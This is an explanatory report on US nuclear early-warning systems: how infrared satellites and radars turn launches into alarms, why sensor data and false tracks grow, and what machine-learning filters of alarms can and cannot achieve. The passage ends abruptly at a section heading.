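# Sensor data growth and machine classification of alarms in nuclear early warning

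## How a heat signature becomes a nuclear warning

A nuclear early warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts through which a nuclear-armed state tries to detect a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States built its first warning radars in the 1950s, against Soviet bombers. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes how a computer network called SAGE collected radar returns at 24 command centres and directed aircraft and missiles to intercept the bombers. Intercontinental ballistic missiles undermined this defence in the 1960s, because the United States could not defend against them and they could have destroyed the command centres long before the first bomber crossed the Arctic.

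A country that cannot stop incoming warheads can still use the minutes of warning before they land to get its bombers into the air, move its leaders to safety and fire its land-based missiles before the attacker destroys them in their silos. An enemy that knows this has less reason to hope that a surprise attack would disarm its victim. Launch on warning means launching a nuclear counterattack after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land.

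The option entered the formal US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. It was already technically possible before then. The first missile warning radars gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice, the Archive notes in a separate history, and infrared satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s.

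Analysts disagree about how much the United States relies on prompt launch. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write that successive administrations have kept the option without relying on it for deterrence. Submarines at sea would survive an attack and bombers could fly away, so the pressure to launch quickly comes from silo-based missiles, which cannot move. Even there, they expect strong pressure only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. The Congressional Research Service reports that other analysts regard prompt launch as the preeminent Cold War option and think the command system was designed to permit it. On either view, the option sets the deadline that the warning chain has to meet.

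According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to US shores might take half as long. Sankaran gives a wider range of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the missile's trajectory.

### One launch, step by step

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes minute by minute the half hour that would follow if Russia fired a land-based missile toward the United States. Blair is a former US missile launch officer, and his timetable is an outsider's estimate, not an official schedule. The two most important commands in it are NORAD, the joint US-Canadian organisation that warns of attacks on North America, and STRATCOM (US Strategic Command), which is in charge of US nuclear forces.

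| Minutes after launch | What happens, according to Blair |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume and transmits the data |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
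| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missile in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon authenticates and transmits it |
| 20–27 | Launch crews check the order, and US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

A large rocket gives off very hot gas while its engines burn, and infrared satellites look for that heat. Blair says a Russian missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes. The main US satellite set is the Space-Based Infrared System. Most of its satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up and keep pace with the Earth's rotation, so each one watches the same region continuously. Other sensors follow long, looping orbits that cover the area around the North Pole, where they can detect missiles from submarines, according to Air & Space Forces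 Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*.

An array of pixels inside the sensor turns infrared radiation into electrical signals, which are used to build an image. Software searches that image for detections, which are points in the sensor's data that stand out enough from their background to pass a set threshold. The background is warm too, so sunlit cloud or hot ground can briefly resemble a target. Engineers call such signals clutter. Any heat source that the satellite does pick out is an infrared event. Infrared events include missiles, explosions, fires and rockets carrying satellites into space.

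A single bright point could be any of those things, so software joins detections from successive images into a track, a series of detections that appear to come from one moving object. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes how the newest US satellites are meant to do this on board. A processor finds detections in the raw images and forms two-dimensional tracks, which record an object's position, its motion through the field of view and its brightness. Older satellites send their data to ground stations for processing. Two satellites that view the same plume from different angles can fix its path in three dimensions. According to the newspaper Gulf Times, fuel and engine design also affect the gases and temperature of a rocket's exhaust, and this "signature" can quickly identify a missile.

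Software can also join unrelated points, such as a series of glints from a cloud bank. This creates a false track, one that corresponds to no missile.

A track becomes an alarm when the system presents it to people as a possible missile launch or attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, which draws on interviews with US Space Force crews, describes three chimes on the operations floor, followed by a quick routine. Operators check the track's trajectory and its developing profile. A second experienced operator looks at the same data and agrees or objects, and the crew passes its report on. Around half a dozen people work on each track.

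The crew's first job is classification, which means deciding what kind of object or event produced the track. Evaluation, which US officials call assessment, is the further step of deciding what the alarm means, above all whether it shows an attack. NORAD is responsible for assessing threats to North America. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground stations send the satellite data to NORAD in Colorado, STRATCOM in Nebraska and the military command centre at the Pentagon, where warning teams give their commanders a first statement of confidence. Blair's timetable allows about three minutes from the first detection to that statement.

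Analysts weigh the sensor data alongside the international situation and any available intelligence. A call to the president is more likely if a crisis is already under way. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officers normally add more senior people to a conference call in stages as the evidence gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president at once.

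### The second sensor

Early warning radars can detect the missile only after it has risen above their horizon. The United States has five main sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles. They could detect a missile from Russia roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, so it can follow a missile whose engines have stopped burning. It also gives a better estimate of where the warhead will land.

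Radar is also useful because it fails in different ways from an infrared camera. A sunlit cloud may fool the camera, but it does not reflect radio waves as a missile does. The United States has turned this into a rule called dual phenomenology, under which "two independent information sources using different physical principles" should confirm an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes this official wording. According to Chambers and colleagues, signals of an incoming attack on the United States must pass this test before officials treat them as a viable threat.

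The president may hear of a missile before the rule is met. In Blair's sequence, the notification comes between minutes four and nine, but the radars report between minutes ten and fifteen. The first notification would therefore rest on infrared data and any available intelligence. Knight-Boyle goes further and warns that a president under such time pressure might order a launch before the ground radars reported. Dual phenomenology seems best understood as a condition for a confident evaluation, since someone could still act before it is met.

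Estimates vary on how much of the half hour the president would have to make a decision. Blair allows about seven minutes for deliberation. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow under ten minutes for absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best. None of these figures is official, and they differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how long the warning and launch procedures take.

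A submarine-launched missile leaves even less time. If the first ten minutes went as they do in Blair's timetable, a missile with a 15-minute flight would leave five minutes for everything else. His timetable has about five minutes passing just between the president's order and the first US missile leaving its silo. The president could hardly launch before impact unless officers shortened the earlier steps, in which people check whether the alarm is real.

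### A launch is not yet an attack

Unlike the missile described so far, most are not heading for the United States. States also test missiles, launch satellites and fire at one another in regional wars, and the same sensors detect all of these launches. The best public account of how US crews sort them comes from a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which STRATCOM may have replaced since. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy that Hayes's institute obtained. The instruction defines a missile threat as a missile event that could threaten North America, Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies. Any other missile event is a "non-threat", and scheduled launches from the United States and Canada have separate categories.

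Hayes, citing a video report, says crews typically count six to 20 missiles during an uneventful shift at Buckley, the Colorado base from which they operate the satellites. That figure covers only missiles, and no current public data show how many events of all kinds the system detects and dismisses each day.

The chimes hardly stopped on 13 April 2024, when Iran launched about 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Because Israel was the target, US crews urgently needed to work out which American and allied forces lay in the path.

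The same distinction explains how a warning can go wrong. A false alarm is an alarm presented to people when no attack is under way. It can begin with a false track or with a real rocket on a harmless flight. A missed launch is a real missile that the system fails to report or treats as harmless. The Russian missile in the example would have been a missed launch if its plume had stayed below the detection threshold, or if the crew had mistaken it for a rocket carrying a satellite.

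Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, because a lower threshold catches fainter missiles but also lets in more clutter. According to STRATCOM's instruction, operators can adjust this balance, but the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Under the instruction, the balance also depends on the type of missile. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders want the report immediately and accept more false ones, because troops may have only minutes to take cover. For a nuclear attack on North America, the instruction requires warning that is "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that real data can often meet that standard, and points out that the same satellites serve both missions. Chambers and colleagues are more reassured, because people have recognised every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision on using nuclear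 weapons.

Russia has a comparable system, descended from a Soviet one that falsely reported an American attack in 1983. China is building its own. US defence officials say Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile about 90 seconds after launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes, which is close to the American pace Blair describes. Russia and China have published far less about their procedures than the United States has, so the public evidence on early warning is largely American.

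### Where a machine might come in

Software already forms the tracks, and the newer proposal is to use machine learning for more of the classification. A machine-learning classifier learns to sort things into categories from many labelled examples, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Given a new track, it might score each possible explanation, such as a ballistic missile, a space launch or a false track.

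US policy does not rule this out. The Congressional Research Service records a 2022 commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also quotes General Anthony Cotton, speaking for STRATCOM, on using artificial intelligence to speed up human decision-making while keeping a human in the loop. The two aims are compatible on paper, but a crew can be in the loop and still see only the tracks a classifier lets through, without ever learning what the classifier discarded.

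The argument for accepting that arrangement rests on the volume of data. Warning sensors are becoming more numerous and more sensitive, and states are firing more missiles, but the crew still has about three minutes. If people can no longer examine the data unaided in that time, a machine has to sort it first. The question is whether the growth of data makes machine sorting necessary before human judgement, or only useful in some parts of the chain.

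## Why an alarm now comes with so much more data

Alarms now come with more data because the United States is buying more warning satellites, the detectors on them are larger and more sensitive, states fire more missiles, and software now goes through data that the military used to discard. These changes affect the amount of raw data and the crew's workload differently. A larger detector produces more raw data all day, even when nothing is burning below it. An extra missile adds a track that a crew has to judge, but almost no raw data, because a camera reads out the same number of pixels whether or not a missile is in view. No single figure can therefore measure the growth, and a very large increase from one change may make little difference to the crew.

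### Counting the satellites

In 1970 the United States launched the first satellite of the Defense Support Program, its original infrared warning system, into geosynchronous orbit, a high orbit in which a satellite stays over one region. According to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026), the programme launched 23 satellites, the last of which went up in 2007 and failed the following year. Fewer than 23 were on duty at any one time, because the launches were spread over 37 years. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) came next, with six geosynchronous satellites and several more sensors in polar orbits.

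Most of the planned growth is in low orbit. The Space Development Agency, which the Pentagon founded in 2019 to get satellites into service faster, is building a network called the Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture. It orders the satellites in batches, called tranches, every two years. GAO lists 616 satellites for the first three operational tranches, but most of them belong to the Transport Layer, which relays data. The Tracking Layer, which GAO counts separately, looks for missiles. The agency first ordered 39 tracking satellites for Tranche 1, then dropped seven after the contractor Raytheon asked to end its contract. Tranche 2 has 54 and Tranche 3 has 72, which brings the total to 158 tracking satellites, about a quarter of the 616.

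Defence Industry Europe's *Space Systems Command and SDA mark successful launch* lists Tranche 1 as 28 tracking satellites and four missile defence demonstrators, matching the 32 that remain in GAO's count.

| System | Orbit | Number | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous | 23 launched since 1970 | Retired in September 2026 |
| SBIRS | Geosynchronous and polar loops | 10, including sensors on other satellites | In service |
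| Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next Gen OPIR) | Geosynchronous and polar loops | 4 | First satellite finished in January |
| Resilient Missile Warning and Tracking | Medium | 24–36 | First launch planned for May 2027 |
| Tracking Layer, Tranches 1–3 | Low | 158 | Eight earlier demonstrators launched |

The plans grew again in July 2026, when the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more satellites from two companies for up to $1.75 billion, as part of the Trump administration's Golden Dome missile defence programme (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). Aviation Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats* describes them as additional to the existing contracts. If all of them fly, the total will rise to 194.

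Very little of this is in orbit. SpaceX launched 27 demonstration satellites in 2023 and 2024, eight for tracking, according to Spaceflight Now's *New U.S. military satellite constellation takes shape with first launch*. The last four shared a rocket with two experimental trackers from the Missile Defense Agency, according to Defense Daily's *Space Systems Command Launches Final Tranche 0 Satellites, Prototype HBTSS Birds*. Operational launches began in September 2025, but the first 42 satellites all belonged to the Transport Layer. So did the 21 launched in July 2026, which Space Systems Command announced in *U. S. Space Force successfully launches additional Tranche 1 satellites*.

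GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives May 2026 as the earliest date for the first launch of the operational tracking satellites, 13 months behind the original plan. Officials blamed supply problems with laser terminals and sensors, and difficulty making the parts work together. An unofficial launch listing, Outrocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, puts the launch in the first half of 2027. The medium-orbit programme's first launch, of six satellites, has slipped eight months to May 2027, and six more satellites are due to launch in February 2028.

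Next Gen OPIR, the successor to SBIRS, has had similar trouble. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that development problems and a queue for rockets had delayed the first launch from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest. The satellite had still not launched in August 2026, although Sodders's *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary* said it had been complete and available for launch since January. The first of two polar satellites should follow in September 2028.

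The Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026, when, according to Albon, it was still preparing to start fielding their successors. The United States therefore seems to have ended that month with fewer operational warning satellites than it had at the start. If crews have too much data today, hundreds of new satellites cannot be the reason. Those satellites are forecast for the late 2020s and early 2030s, and their programmes have repeatedly missed their dates.

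These counts are also purely American. They say nothing about how fast the Russian or Chinese systems are growing.

### From satellites to coverage

Even when the new satellites are up, coverage will not grow in proportion to their number. A 2023 Congressional Budget Office comparison, cited by GAO, found that four satellites in geosynchronous orbit, eight in medium orbit or 72 in low orbit give comparable coverage of the globe. A satellite in low orbit sees a small patch of ground and moves over it quickly, so it can watch any one area for only about ten minutes before another has to take over.

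Dividing the satellite counts by these numbers gives a rough measure of global coverage. The six geosynchronous SBIRS satellites provide about one and a half global coverages. The 158 low satellites provide 2.2, the 24 to 36 in medium orbit provide between 3 and 4.5, and the two geosynchronous satellites of Next Gen OPIR provide half of one. Leaving polar sensors aside, the new systems have more than thirty times as many satellites as SBIRS but only four to five times the coverage. This estimate ignores differences between satellites in the same orbit, but the gap between the two increases is too large for those differences to explain.

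The programme office told GAO it was aiming for "global stereo coverage", in which more than one satellite can view any place at any time. The low-orbit result of about two coverages fits that aim. The second view improves the evidence about the same launch rather than revealing another one.

Some of the new satellites are meant to help the network survive an attack. The few satellites in geosynchronous orbit are valuable and easy to find, so an enemy might target them. Losing one satellite out of 158 would matter much less. Satellites in low orbit also last only about five years, and the agency plans to replace Tranche 1 with Tranche 4 and continue in the same way. Adding up every tranche it orders would therefore count the same places in the network several times.

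Two satellite networks can cover the same area and collect very different amounts of raw data. If every satellite carried the same detector, 72 in low orbit would collect 18 times as much as four in geosynchronous orbit. The extra pixels show the same area in more detail. The Pentagon wants that detail because Russia and China have demonstrated hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, spend most of their flight inside the atmosphere and can manoeuvre. These missiles are harder to detect and follow than an ordinary ballistic missile, whose booster is bright and whose path is easy to predict.

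Many more satellites will also report the same missile. If low satellites could each follow a missile for ten minutes of a 30-minute flight, with two watching at any moment, at least six would report it. If a crew received each report separately, better coverage would multiply its work. Sensor fusion is meant to prevent this by combining data from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. In the low-orbit network, a ground system will fuse the tracks from individual satellites. GAO reports that the agency had to add a fusion application to the ground contract in August 2024, along with other work that the original contract had left out.

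### What one detector produces

The detectors are improving too, though the public figures are vague. GAO expects Next Gen OPIR sensors to be more sensitive than those on SBIRS. One subcontractor told its auditors that missile warning needs detectors with high sensitivity and a large format, meaning many pixels. Sodders writes that Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites, advertises "3x capabilities" against faster and dimmer missiles, but the command doesn't explain what has tripled.

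A detector with more pixels produces more raw data, even if it detects nothing new. Increasing its sensitivity without adding pixels doesn't change the volume of raw data, but more points in each image may rise above the detection threshold.

An illustrative example shows the scale. It does not describe any actual satellite. Take a square detector of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels that records the brightness of each pixel with 14 bits and takes 10 images a second:

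- 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million pixels in each image
- 16.8 million × 14 bits × 10 images = about 2.3 billion bits, or 2.3 gigabits, a second
- 2.3 gigabits a second, for 24 hours = about 25 terabytes a day

Doubling the number of pixels along each side would quadruple the daily total of data, and doubling the frame rate would double it. A detector with half as many pixels along each side and the same frame rate would yield about 6 terabytes a day. If all 158 tracking satellites carried one detector like the example and ran it constantly, they would collect about 4,000 terabytes a day. Compressing the data or reading out only part of the detector would reduce these totals.

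Suppose a missile's engines burn for five minutes in view of this detector, and the satellite, or software on the ground, sends a 1,000-byte track message every second. That size is generous for the handful of numbers that describe a track. The missile covers 5 by 5 pixels, and an analyst checking for cloud or hot ground around it looks at a window of 100 by 100 pixels.

| Quantity in the illustrative example | Amount over five minutes |
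|---|---|
| Everything the detector collects | 88 gigabytes |
| Data sent to the ground, if the satellite sends every image | 88 gigabytes |
| Data sent to the ground, if the satellite sends only track messages | 0.3 megabytes |
| Pixels that contain the missile | 0.13 megabytes |
| Pixels that contain the missile and its surroundings | About 50 megabytes |

The track messages are nearly 300,000 times smaller than the raw images. The window around the missile is bigger than the messages, but still only the size of a short video clip. A person or a machine first has to find the right window. Someone could then watch the whole clip in the five minutes it took to record, or glance at a few frames.

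### What reaches the crew

Claims about a flood of sensor data often confuse these quantities. The 25 terabytes a day is the amount collected, and no crew has ever had to look through that much by eye. Software can already discard most of it with a fixed threshold, without machine learning.

How much data a satellite sends to the ground depends on where the data is processed. The new low-orbit satellites are meant to process it on board, partly because each one passes over a given ground station only briefly and would need a very fast link to send everything. The network relies on lasers for those links, which have been slow to arrive. According to GAO, the Space Development Agency first showed a laser link between satellites from two demonstration contractors in December 2024. An agency official told GAO that the demonstrators had tracked a short-range ballistic missile through to the last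 phase of its flight and sent raw data to the ground. This shows that satellites in low orbit can follow a missile, but no one has yet shown that the network meant to deliver finished tracks works at scale.

The amount of data shown to a crew could stay almost constant while the other quantities grow. If a new detector has ten times as many pixels and the software picks out the same missile, the crew still sees one track. The crew's work increases when the software presents more tracks, or when each track comes with more evidence to weigh.

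GAO describes two kinds of sensor for Tranche 1. Sensors with a wide field of view search for launches without prompting. Sensors with a narrower, "medium" field of view wait for a cue and then look at a specific place, where they can follow an object more accurately. The first track of a missile therefore triggers the collection of more data about it. An alarm that once rested on one or two infrared views might come with several wide views, a close-up, a fused path and later a radar track. Each addition could help a crew tell a missile from a sunlit cloud. But on Blair's timetable, the crew would still have about three minutes to make its first report, and resolving any disagreement between the sources would take some of that time.

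### More missiles, more tracks

The number of missiles in the air affects a crew's workload more directly than the volume of data does, but there is little public evidence that this number has grown. Hayes's count is from an uneventful shift at Buckley, and the Iranian barrage of April 2024 was extraordinary, so comparing the two shows how widely the workload can vary but can't establish a trend.

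Even a barrage of that size produces little data for a computer to process. In the illustrative example, 300 missiles that each burned for five minutes would generate about 90 megabytes of track messages, roughly a thousandth of what one detector collects in the same time. The constraint is the number of people, because no crew could assign its usual half a dozen members to each of hundreds of tracks at once.

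Additional satellites make fusion most important during a large salvo. With two satellites watching each launch, 300 missiles would produce 600 two-dimensional tracks, and the software would have to pair them correctly while the missiles were flying close together. Pairing errors could lead the software to report missiles that do not exist or to count two real missiles as one.

### Data that nobody used to examine

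The remaining source of growth is data that existing sensors collect. Older systems threw away much of it, and newer software can recover it. The best-known figure comes from NORAD's experience with the North Warning System, a chain of 25 long-range and 36 short-range radars that stretches nearly 3,000 miles across the Arctic, from the Aleutian Islands to Baffin Island. The United States and Canada first fielded the radars in the late 1980s.

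In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, told reporters that "about 98 percent of the data" from these radars had previously gone unanalysed, Defense Daily reported. He said that a machine-learning program called Pathfinder now allowed NORAD to assess all of it.

The 98 percent figure does not show that nuclear warning crews were missing almost everything. The North Warning System watches for aircraft and cruise missiles, and its radars are separate from the five sites that would confirm a ballistic missile attack. VanHerck also did not say what the 98 percent consisted of, and much of any radar's raw data is likely to be empty sky, weather and echoes from the ground. The share of data a system discards is therefore a poor measure of the share of threats it misses. In the illustrative example above, an analyst who looked only at the window around the missile would ignore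 more than 99.9 percent of the pixels and lose nothing that mattered.

There is some evidence that the discarded data held real targets. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, civilian and commercial sensors, according to Air Force Times, and NORAD tested it on recordings from the day in 2015 when a man flew a gyrocopter into the middle of Washington. No single system had noticed the aircraft at the time, but Pathfinder found it easily. Two senior NORAD officers wrote in a 2020 paper, quoted by Defense Daily, that the software had also picked out very small drones that they had thought the old system could not detect.

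The gyrocopter test is persuasive evidence that separate sensors can each record part of a picture that none of them shows alone. It is a weaker test of classification, because the developers knew that an aircraft was there and roughly where to look. The published account also doesn't include the number of false tracks the software produced from the same recordings, which matters because a system that flags everything would also have found the gyrocopter.

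By 2021, according to VanHerck, NORAD's air defence sectors were using Pathfinder every day in place of a routine that had depended heavily on phone calls. Mike Brown, who ran the Pentagon unit that helped to develop it, said that operators had about 12 minutes to decide whether an attack on North American airspace was real, and that the software had cut minutes from the process. He did not say how much of the time saved came from machine learning and how much from putting everything on one screen. In February 2021 Kinetica announced a five-year, $100 million Air Force contract to supply Pathfinder's database. VanHerck also expected to feed in data from future over-the-horizon radars.

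Infrared warning has a similar problem. Space Systems Command is replacing the ground software for its warning satellites with Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders reports that Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who managed the programme, said the older system was not meant to handle "the sheer amount of data" that operators now receive. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, another official on the programme, gave two further reasons for replacing it. Data had often stayed in separate systems that could not share it, and some of the data that analysts had set aside might be useful for other missions. The article comes from the command's public affairs office, and neither officer gave a figure for the overload.

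FORGE began with a contract in August 2020. It processes data from SBIRS and did the same for the Defense Support Program before that system retired. Its designers also want it to process data from the new medium-orbit and low-orbit satellites, and eventually from the ground radars, so that operators can match a heat signature with a radar track.

The system has entered service in stages. The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the hardware in April 2024 and a second delivery, with new data-processing software, on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command said that the new software would be faster and more accurate and would automate more of the work with infrared sensors. FORGE's first role at Buckley was to support regional operations and technical intelligence. The round-the-clock warning mission belongs to the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which the programme planned to support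 by early 2027. On that schedule, the crews with the most direct responsibility for nuclear warning would rely at least partly on the older system for most of 2026.

Pathfinder and FORGE are both responses to more data than people could use, but the public arguments for them differ. VanHerck credited machine learning with making the Arctic radar data usable. The officers behind FORGE talked about processing power, shared data and better displays, and did not mention machine learning.

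## Why more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks

"As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get," John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman who works with missile warning data, told C4ISRNET. His company was developing software to remove false tracks for the Space Force, so he had a commercial reason to say this, but the arithmetic of detection mostly supports his claim. The increase comes more from real heat sources that older sensors were too crude to register than from random noise in the sensor, which probably explains little of it.

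### The detection threshold

A pixel's reading flickers from one image to the next, even when the ground below doesn't change. Some of the flicker comes from the electronics and some from the irregular arrival of the infrared light. Software therefore estimates the normal background at each pixel, subtracts it and tests whether the remainder exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually measure the threshold in standard deviations, each roughly the typical size of the flicker.

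The false detection rate is the share of tests on pixels without a missile that exceed the threshold. Engineers often call this the false alarm rate, although nobody has received an alarm at this stage. The miss rate is the share of tests on pixels with a missile that stay below the threshold.

If the flicker follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, a single function gives both rates. Let Q(x) be the share of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations above its average. For a threshold of t standard deviations, and a missile that adds s standard deviations to the pixel's reading:

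- false detection rate = Q(t)
- miss rate = Q(s − t)

No choice of threshold lowers both rates at once.

The illustrative detector has 4,096 by 4,096 pixels and takes 10 images a second, so it makes about 168 million of these tests every second. Q(5) is about one in 3.5 million, so a threshold of five standard deviations gives about 48 false detections a second. Q(6) is about one in a billion, so a threshold of six gives about one every six seconds. In the table, the dim missile adds six standard deviations to a pixel's reading and the brighter one adds eight.

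| Threshold, in standard deviations | False detections from noise | Chance of detecting the dim missile in one image | Chance of detecting the brighter missile in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,300 a second | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 48 a second | 84% | 99.9% |
| 6 | One every 6 seconds | 50% | 98% |
| 7 | One every 78 minutes | 16% | 84% |

A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the chance of detection against the false detection rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the curve. Getting a better curve requires a sensor or an algorithm that separates missiles from their background more clearly. With a quarter less noise in the detector, for example, the dim missile in the table would stand out as clearly as the brighter one does now. At a threshold of six standard deviations, the chance of detecting the dim missile would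 rise from 50 to 98 percent, with no increase in false detections from noise.

On this evidence, greater sensitivity appears to have only benefits. Adding pixels also does little harm. Quadrupling the number of pixels would quadruple the number of false detections at the same threshold, but raising the threshold by about 5 percent would cancel the increase.

A quieter detector's noise has a smaller standard deviation, so the same threshold of five standard deviations corresponds to a fainter source. The sensor can then detect dimmer missiles, but it also detects everything else on Earth with a brightness between the old threshold and the new one. An engineer could keep the old brightness limit and have fewer false detections than before, but the sensor would then miss the dim missiles it was bought to detect.

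### Why clutter is worse than noise

The bell-curve calculation fails for clutter because clutter varies so much from place to place. Suppose that one percent of the illustrative detector's pixels cover broken, sunlit cloud, where the readings fluctuate twice as much as elsewhere. A threshold that is five standard deviations in the rest of the image is then only two and a half in the cloudy patch. The patch would produce about 10,400 false detections a second, more than 200 times as many as noise produces in the whole image. The one percent and the doubling are invented, but they show how a small area of cloud can account for most of the false detections.

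Raising the threshold everywhere to suit the cloud would halve the detector's sensitivity over clear ground. Software can instead set a separate threshold for each area, based on how much the background there fluctuates. This controls false detections, but a missile rising through the cloudy patch would have to be twice as bright as one over calm sea to be detected, so misses would be concentrated where the clutter is worst.

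Even this correction assumes that a bell curve of the right width describes the cloud. Real backgrounds tend to produce extreme readings more often than a bell curve predicts. A glint or a fire can be far brighter than anything around it, and the edge of a cloud can light up a row of pixels at once. If the satellite shakes slightly, a sharp boundary between cold sea and warm land shifts across the pixels, so they brighten and fade even though nothing on the ground has changed.

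The sensor can also create misleading patterns. Sean Kirkpatrick, who then ran the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, showed an example in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Mission, Activities, Oversight, and Budget* (2023). Infrared video from a drone over South Asia showed a fast object with what looked like an exhaust trail. Analysts checked the video frame by frame and found that the trail followed the camera's movement rather than the object's. An overlap in the way the sensor read out its images had produced the trail. The object was a commuter aircraft, and the sensor had picked up the heat of its engines. A warning crew with three minutes would not have time for this analysis.

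### How joining detections removes most errors

Tracking software filters out noise by checking whether a detection recurs nearby in the next image, a tenth of a second later. A missile will still be there, but noise rarely produces a second spike near the first. Suppose the software searches a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the next image after each detection. The chance that noise alone exceeds five standard deviations somewhere in those 25 pixels is about one in 140,000. Requiring two detections in a row would therefore cut false detections from 48 a second to one every 48 minutes, and requiring three would cut them to one every 13 years.

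This margin lets an engineer lower the threshold. At four standard deviations, the software could require five detections in a row, which takes half a second, and noise would still produce a false track only once in about 15 years. The dim missile would have an 89 percent chance of being detected in all five images, compared with 60 percent for three images in a row at the higher threshold. Requiring more detections at a lower threshold is therefore better, provided that the errors in successive images are independent.

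Errors from clutter tend to recur from one image to the next. A cloud edge that is bright in one image will probably be bright in the next, and it may drift slowly across the picture like a real object. If half of the 10,400 detections from the cloudy patch reappeared each time, 2,600 a second would pass a test that requires a detection in three consecutive images. The software then has to check how each point moves and how its brightness changes. Most cloud edges fail this check because they don't climb and accelerate like a missile. Those that pass become false tracks, so the false tracks that reach the later stages are the ones that most resemble missiles.

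### What 1,200 false tracks per launch means

The best-known public figure comes from Sodders (2023), *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, which reports that the warning system produces about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These are false tracks as the term is used here, because the comparison is with real missiles, not real attacks. A proof-of-concept study for the Northrop Grumman software found that machine learning could remove 80 percent of the false tracks without discarding any real events.

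Removing 80 percent of 1,200 leaves 240. The share of tracks that are real changes as follows:

- before: 1 ÷ (1 + 1,200) = 0.08 percent
- after: 1 ÷ (1 + 240) = 0.41 percent

The filter makes each remaining track five times as likely to be real, but more than 99 percent of those left are still false. This is because the base rate, the share of real tracks among all those the system examines, is so low that removing most of the false tracks still leaves far more false tracks than real ones. For half of the remaining tracks to be real, the filter would have to remove 1,199 of every 1,200 false tracks, or 99.92 percent.

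The same base rate makes overall accuracy a useless measure, because a program that labelled every track false would be right 99.92 percent of the time while missing every missile.

Several filters in a row could remove far more false tracks. If each removed 80 percent of the false tracks it received, the number per real launch would fall from 1,200 to 240, then 48, then about 10, then two. After a fifth filter, about 72 percent of the remaining tracks would be real. This works only if the filters make unrelated mistakes. Five programs analyzing the same infrared images are unlikely to do so, so a ground radar would make a better second filter.

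Filters can also discard real launches, and these losses add up when several filters are used in a row. Sodders reports no such losses in a study of more than 100,000 tracks but does not say how many were real, so it is hard to judge how reassuring the result is. Suppose the filter's true loss rate were one real launch in a hundred. For every 100 launches, it would remove 96,000 false tracks and one real missile. If a crew needed ten seconds to dismiss a false track, the filter would save about 270 hours of work for each missile it discarded. Five such filters in a row would discard nearly five missiles in every hundred.

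Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which missile the filter discards. Losing a record of a routine test would do little harm. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports a general's statement that the Space Force's warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches in two years. If "thousands" is read as 2,000, the lowest possible figure, a filter that discarded one percent of real launches would have lost 20 over that period, and one that discarded 0.1 percent would have lost two. In a salvo of 300 missiles, a one percent rate would lose three on average, and the other 297 would still reveal the attack. The average is less reassuring if the errors share a cause, because a filter that misjudged one type of missile might discard every missile of that type.

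### Figures that do not fit together

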